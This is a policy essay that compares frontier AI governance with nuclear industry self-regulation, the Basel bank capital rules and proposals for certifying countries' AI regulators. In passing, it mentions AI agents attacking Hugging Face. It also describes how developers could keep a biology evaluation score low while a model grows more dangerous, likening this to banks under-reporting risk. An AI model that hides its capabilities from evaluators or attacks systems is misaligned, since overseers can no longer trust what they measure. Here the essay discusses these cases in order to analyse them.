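King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions controlled by "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to impose sanctions. Competition law limits how far an association can punish its members, and an association can protect them by improving the industry's image without improving its conduct. The oil spill commission similarly advised drillers to keep any safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, their lobby group. If AI developers give the Frontier Model Forum a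 role in enforcing standards, they would be wise to keep it separate from their lobby groups.

### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation and argue that voluntary bodies can be useful in AI by drawing on developers' expertise and money. Two of the conditions that helped INPO are also present in AI, since there are few frontier developers and each would notice if another stopped taking part. The six that signed the White House accord could meet more easily than INPO's 26 chief executives.

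An accident at one developer also harms the others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the political response covered companies whose models had no part in the attack. A worse accident could lead to a ban or a long pause for every developer, just as Fukushima helped end nuclear power in Germany.

But AI developers' interests are less closely tied together than those of nuclear companies. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic within days, whereas a Philadelphia household in the 1980s could not switch electricity suppliers on learning that its supplier's nuclear operators had been asleep. A rival's accident may therefore bring a developer new customers as well as more attention from regulators, and a developer that expects to gain from an accident has less reason to help prevent it.

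Competition makes INPO's kind of inspection harder too. Many of its inspectors work for other power companies. In AI, this would mean letting Google's engineers spend two weeks inside OpenAI, reading internal records and questioning staff about unreleased models. The oil spill commission heard the same worry about drilling companies, whose technology varies more than that of nuclear plants. An AI institute would probably need to hire permanent inspectors at salaries that match what developers pay, or borrow staff from universities and government institutes.

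### Measures, licences and newcomers

INPO can compare nuclear plants by counting emergency shutdowns and measuring workers' exposure to radiation. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because the law required plants to report their chemical releases. No comparable measure exists for frontier models, and even national institutes have obtained different scores for the same model. If an AI institute rated a developer poorly, the developer's chief executive could plausibly dispute the test.

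This is a reason to start work on measures early rather than to give up. INPO had no inspection method when it opened, and took a few years to develop one by studying what needed inspecting. The companies weren't always so cooperative either. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each had behaved like an "island unto itself". But reactors come in a few types and run for decades, so INPO could refine its methods on the same machines. An AI inspector on INPO's two-year cycle would return to find all the models from the last visit replaced.

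The lack of a licensing regulator is harder to make up for. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which the industry rarely saw but always knew was there. A penalty is more likely to improve safety if a company can see how to avoid it. Philadelphia Electric knew that to reopen Peach Bottom it had to submit a detailed plan for approval, pass an inspection and wait for the NRC's commissioners to decide, after public meetings on the plan. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take Anthropic's models off the market, but companies did not know what would lead it to do so.

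The electricity industry shows how much the regulator matters. Power companies that opposed federal rules on coal ash, a toxic waste, offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008, an earthen dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The Authority also ran nuclear reactors overseen by INPO and the NRC, so it belonged to one of the strictest voluntary regimes in the country for its reactors while relying on one of the weakest for its coal ash.

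INPO now has to persuade new companies to join, a difficulty AI developers would face from the beginning. Dozens of new companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build novel types of small reactor. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, thought it "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors.

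Their hesitation is understandable, since INPO built its methods around large conventional plants. But the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair justifies this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If the NRC extended that trust to companies outside INPO, the least experienced operators would receive the least oversight from both the NRC and INPO.

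## The Basel Committee and bank rules agreed without a treaty

The nuclear and chemical programmes rest on promises between companies, whereas bank supervisors agree on rules with their counterparts abroad, without a treaty. Their governments then write the rules into law, so a bank in Frankfurt or Singapore has to obey them even though the Basel Committee, which drafted them, has no authority over either country. For large banks, the rules also depend on estimates that the banks make themselves, much as AI developers assess their own models.

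### A committee with no power to enforce

In June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of a trading day. Foreign banks that had already paid Herstatt for currency never received it. The central banks of a group of wealthy countries responded by setting up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by KNF, the Polish financial regulator. Those jurisdictions include the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

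The Basel Committee's charter gives its decisions no legal force, so the committee relies on its members' commitments. The members agree on standards by consensus, and each then uses its own powers to enact and enforce them, as *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes. Countries therefore adopt the standards voluntarily, but once a country has enacted them, its banks must comply.

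The best-known standards concern capital, the money that comes from a bank's owners and from profits it has kept. Capital absorbs the first losses when loans go bad. Banks usually prefer less capital because deposits and borrowing are cheaper, but the public may have to pay if a bank runs out. A government that demands more capital than its neighbours puts its banks at a disadvantage, so governments have the same reason to act together as the two developers in the earlier example.

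Markets provide some of the pressure to comply. Investors and other banks compare capital ratios across countries, and a bank whose home country's rules look lax may have to pay more to borrow.

Access to foreign markets is a stronger incentive. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard and signaled that they might apply it to foreign banks operating in their markets. Japanese banks were expanding in both countries with relatively little capital, and Japan joined the agreement within months. In 1988, the whole committee adopted a version of it, now known as Basel I. Since 1991, American law has also made a foreign bank's entry depend on how well its home authorities supervise it.

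The committee began publishing reviews of its members in 2012. Supervisors from other countries check whether a member has adopted the standards on time and whether its rules match them, and publish a grade. Several members corrected their rules before their reviews were finished. But in 2014 the reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept some of the exemptions they had criticised. The embarrassment of a poor grade seems to work best on small departures that a government doesn't care much about.

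### One loan book, two capital ratios

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Each loan counts towards those assets at a percentage of its value, called its risk weight. Under Basel I, almost any loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a large, stable manufacturer as for an equal loan to a struggling restaurant. The rule therefore gave banks little reason to choose the safer borrower.

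Basel II, which took effect in Europe in 2007, let large banks calculate the weights with their own models, provided a supervisor approved the models first. A bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

Suppose two banks hold exactly the same €100 billion of company loans and have €5 billion of capital each, but their models disagree about the risk:

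| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk weight | 41% | 58% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €41 billion | €58 billion |
| Capital ratio | 5 ÷ 41 = 12.2% | 5 ÷ 58 = 8.6% |
| Capital needed for the 8% minimum | €3.3 billion | €4.6 billion |

Bank A looks much safer, although a wave of defaults would hurt both banks equally. Bank A could pay about €1.7 billion to its shareholders and still meet the minimum, while Bank B could pay only €0.4 billion. A lower risk estimate is therefore worth a lot of money to the bank that makes it. A developer benefits similarly when it judges that its model falls below a risk threshold, because it can release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards.

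The two weights in the table are realistic. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that, among 61 banks using the advanced version, a quarter gave corporate loans an average weight of about 41% or less and a quarter gave them 58% or more. But the banks had lent to different companies, so some may have had safer loans. The committee estimated that differences in banks' assets could explain up to three quarters of the variation in their average credit risk weights.

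### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

To isolate the rest, the committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The loans were hypothetical, with a standard type and no specified amount. But each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it actually dealt with, so most of the estimates were ones the banks already used to calculate their capital.

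The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many governments, even the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments and large companies rarely default, so the banks had little data and relied on judgement. Many applied one fixed figure to most of their loans.

The committee then assumed that each of the 32 banks had a capital ratio of 10% and calculated how that ratio would change if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The resulting ratios would range from 7.8% to 11.8%. For 22 of the banks, the ratio would change by less than one percentage point.

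That result is fairly reassuring for most banks, but it covers only loans to governments, banks and large companies, about 40% of the participants' credit risk. The differences would be larger if the banks' other estimates diverged in the same way. The exercise also can't show which banks were right, because nobody knows the true risk, and an outlier may have been the only careful bank. The Basel Committee (2013) again found significant variation that December, when it compared banks' models for trading risks.

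Data is even scarcer for frontier AI. Bank supervisors have some defaults to study, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of mass-casualty attack that company frameworks are meant to prevent. Developers may likewise find it easier to agree on which of two models is more dangerous than on whether either has crossed a threshold.

An AI safety institute could easily copy this exercise. It could give several developers the same test results for an invented model and ask each to decide, under its own safety framework, whether it could release the model and with what safeguards. Because the model would be invented, no developer would have to reveal an unreleased one. The exercise would compare the decisions companies make from the same results, whereas the joint tests by national institutes compared the scores that testers obtained.

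The committee also gave a reason to keep some differences. If all banks used the same model, they would make the same mistakes and might all sell the same assets at once. Developers that all relied on one test could likewise miss the same danger.

### German banks and the reward for optimism

The 2013 exercise shows that banks' estimates differed but not why. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found evidence that the capital rules had distorted the estimates.

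The study used German records of individual loans and relied on the gradual introduction of Basel II. Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own risk estimate and others still under the old fixed weights. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but a lower estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the first.

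Suppose a machine-tool company had borrowed from two such banks. One loan was already under the new rules and the other was waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same on average. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22–29% lower where they affected the capital requirement. At a typical level of risk, that reduced the requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

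The loans were no safer. Losses on them were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates banks charged. The banks therefore seem to have priced in risks that they left out of their reports to supervisors. Using actual default rates instead of the reported estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, and their data cover one country up to 2012, a period that included a severe recession. But the underestimates were largest where banks had most to gain, for example at banks that were short of capital. They were also larger under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more discretion. Innocent errors would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

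The gap was widest for loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so the evidence does not suggest that bankers simply lowered the figures for those loans. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A bank could follow its approved model exactly and still lend more to companies whose risks the model missed.

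AI developers could do the same without falsifying a test. If a framework restricts models that do well on a biology test, a team may choose training methods that keep the score down even as the model becomes more useful to an attacker in practice. An honest evaluator would then report an accurate score that no longer measured the danger.

The German case also suggests that legal powers have limits. The supervisors could inspect the banks and refuse to approve their models, which is more than any American official can do with a frontier model. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a slightly optimistic assumption is hard to find among so many. The reform also helped the largest banks grow, because only they could afford the systems it required. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old method.

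The researchers used interest rates as a second source of information about what banks believed. An auditor could look for similar evidence at an AI developer. If a company reports that a model poses little risk but allows only a few trusted employees to use it, the auditor should ask what the employees know that the report leaves out.

### A limit on what a bank's model can save

The committee responded in December 2017 with an "output floor". Large banks can still use their own models, but they must also calculate their risk-weighted assets by a standard method with weights the committee sets. Their total must be at least 72.5% of the standard result.

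If the standard method gave the loans in the earlier example an average weight of 80%, the floor would be 72.5% of that, or 58%. Bank A would have to use 58% instead of 41%, and its capital ratio would fall from 12.2% to 8.6%, the same as Bank B's. Bank A would also gain nothing by lowering its estimate further, to 30% or 20%.

The floor works without anyone having to prove that a bank has cheated, which is useful because intent is hard to establish. Still, Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018), a commentary on the final rules, calls it "a dubious assumption at best" that banks don't try to game the system.

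The floor also has drawbacks. A bank whose loans really are very safe must hold more capital than it needs, and may switch to riskier loans that earn more interest for the same capital requirement. A bank well above the floor can still gain from optimistic estimates. The standard method also has to be reasonably good, since the floor is a fraction of its result.

An equivalent for AI would require a minimum level of protection for any model that passes a simple shared test, regardless of the developer's own analysis. For example, a model that can complete a set of publicly known hacking tasks might need strong security for its weights even if its developer considers it harmless. Such a rule would sometimes burden developers of harmless models, and it would miss dangers that the test doesn't cover.

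### Nine years to adopt an agreement

The committee wanted its members to apply the 2017 package from January 2022, but postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic. By early December 2026, the United States still had no final rule.

In 2023, American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and the banks campaigned hard against the proposal. The regulators withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new ones, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). In *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, Koyluoglu (2026) expects the new proposals to reduce the capital banks must hold. The American version of an agreement meant to make banks safer may therefore leave them with less protection than before.

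The new proposals did not set a deadline either (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Without one, a bank's risk managers struggle to get money and staff to prepare. Banking and housing groups asked for the rules to start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

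Other members did not want to get too far ahead of the United States. In January 2025, Britain postponed its start by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. Canada had already begun to phase in the floor, but the following month it paused the increase at 67.5% until further notice. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but has repeatedly delayed the part on trading risks, where its banks compete most directly with American ones.

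These governments behaved like the developer that keeps assessing only while its rival does. But the agreement did not collapse. The older Basel standards stayed in force, and most members went ahead with at least part of the new package. The United States is stricter in one respect, because a 2010 law stops large banks from using their own models to get below a domestic standard capital requirement.

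The delay is still a bad sign for AI. Bank supervisors had a permanent committee, decades of practice and a shared definition of what they were regulating, yet one hesitant power held up the others for years. If governments took nine years to adopt a standard for testing frontier models, the tests would be useless by the time they took effect.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for AI that relies more on market access. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. The organisation would certify countries, and national regulators would license the companies, large data centres and most powerful models within their borders.

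Countries that joined would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. A government that regulated its developers poorly would damage its whole AI industry, so even careful companies there would have a reason to press for better regulation.

The proposal draws on three existing systems:

| | What the international body checks | What can happen to a country that falls short |
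|---|---|---|
| Aviation (International Civil Aviation Organization) | Whether a state oversees its airlines properly | Other states, including the US, can ban its airlines |
| Shipping (International Maritime Organization) | Whether a state applies the shipping rules | Foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
| Money laundering (Financial Action Task Force) | Whether a state has the right laws and whether they work | It goes on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary |

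In each case, the international body publishes its findings and individual states or businesses impose the penalty. The body doesn't need an enforcement arm, and no state has to wait for the UN Security Council. The body can also help countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan's aviation authority in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

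Trager and colleagues note that the share of countries complying with the money-laundering recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledge that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen. Their aviation figures have a similar weakness. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, but better aircraft must explain much of the decline.

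Under certification, each country's own officials would carry out the inspections, so American developers would not have to show their methods to Chinese inspectors, nor Chinese developers to American inspectors. Small countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, a state that punishes a rule-breaker bears a cost for everyone else's benefit, so it is tempted to leave the job to others. Under this condition, a state that refused to restrict trade would lose its own certificate. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow to keep trading with them.

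### Objections to certification

The leading powers would have to take part, and they would probably refuse now. In 1987, the countries with the most attractive financial markets wanted a common standard and could threaten to shut others out of those markets. In AI, the United States has the strongest models and much of the influence over chip supplies, but its government rejects international controls. A group of countries without the United States would have to cut its own businesses off from most of the best models. The EU can already restrict a dangerous model in its own market, but banning a whole country's AI would do it far more harm.

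The proposal also assumes that countries with advanced AI industries will soon license them, which seemed more likely in 2023 than it does now. If the United States has no regulator of frontier models, an international body cannot certify one there.

Even if both powers joined, each would have to trust the other's officials. A government has little to gain from letting its airliners crash, but one seeking a military advantage might overlook weak safeguards at its best developer. The organisation would check whether the regulator had adequate rules and staff, but it could miss a quiet decision to exempt one company from those rules.

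Trade restrictions are harder to apply to software than to ships. A port inspector can board a vessel and look at its equipment, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to work for software. Open-weight models are even harder to restrict, since people can download them without buying anything from the country that produced them.

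The lack of agreed measures may be the most difficult problem. Bank supervisors can eventually compare predicted default rates with actual defaults, and aviation authorities can count crashes. Frontier AI has no such measure yet, so a country that lost its certificate could dispute the test, as could a developer that received a poor rating. Trager and colleagues make their proposal conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards, which is what governments have found hardest to reach.

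The system would not cover military AI, which Trager and colleagues exclude because they expect slower progress there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, often with unpublished rules applying instead. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its army used a model that no civilian regulator had seen.

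Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of like-minded countries could start, although others might not accept its standards as legitimate. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could begin by reviewing each other's rules for frontier models and publishing the results, as the Basel Committee's members do with bank rules. They would not need to start with import bans or wait for the United States or China.
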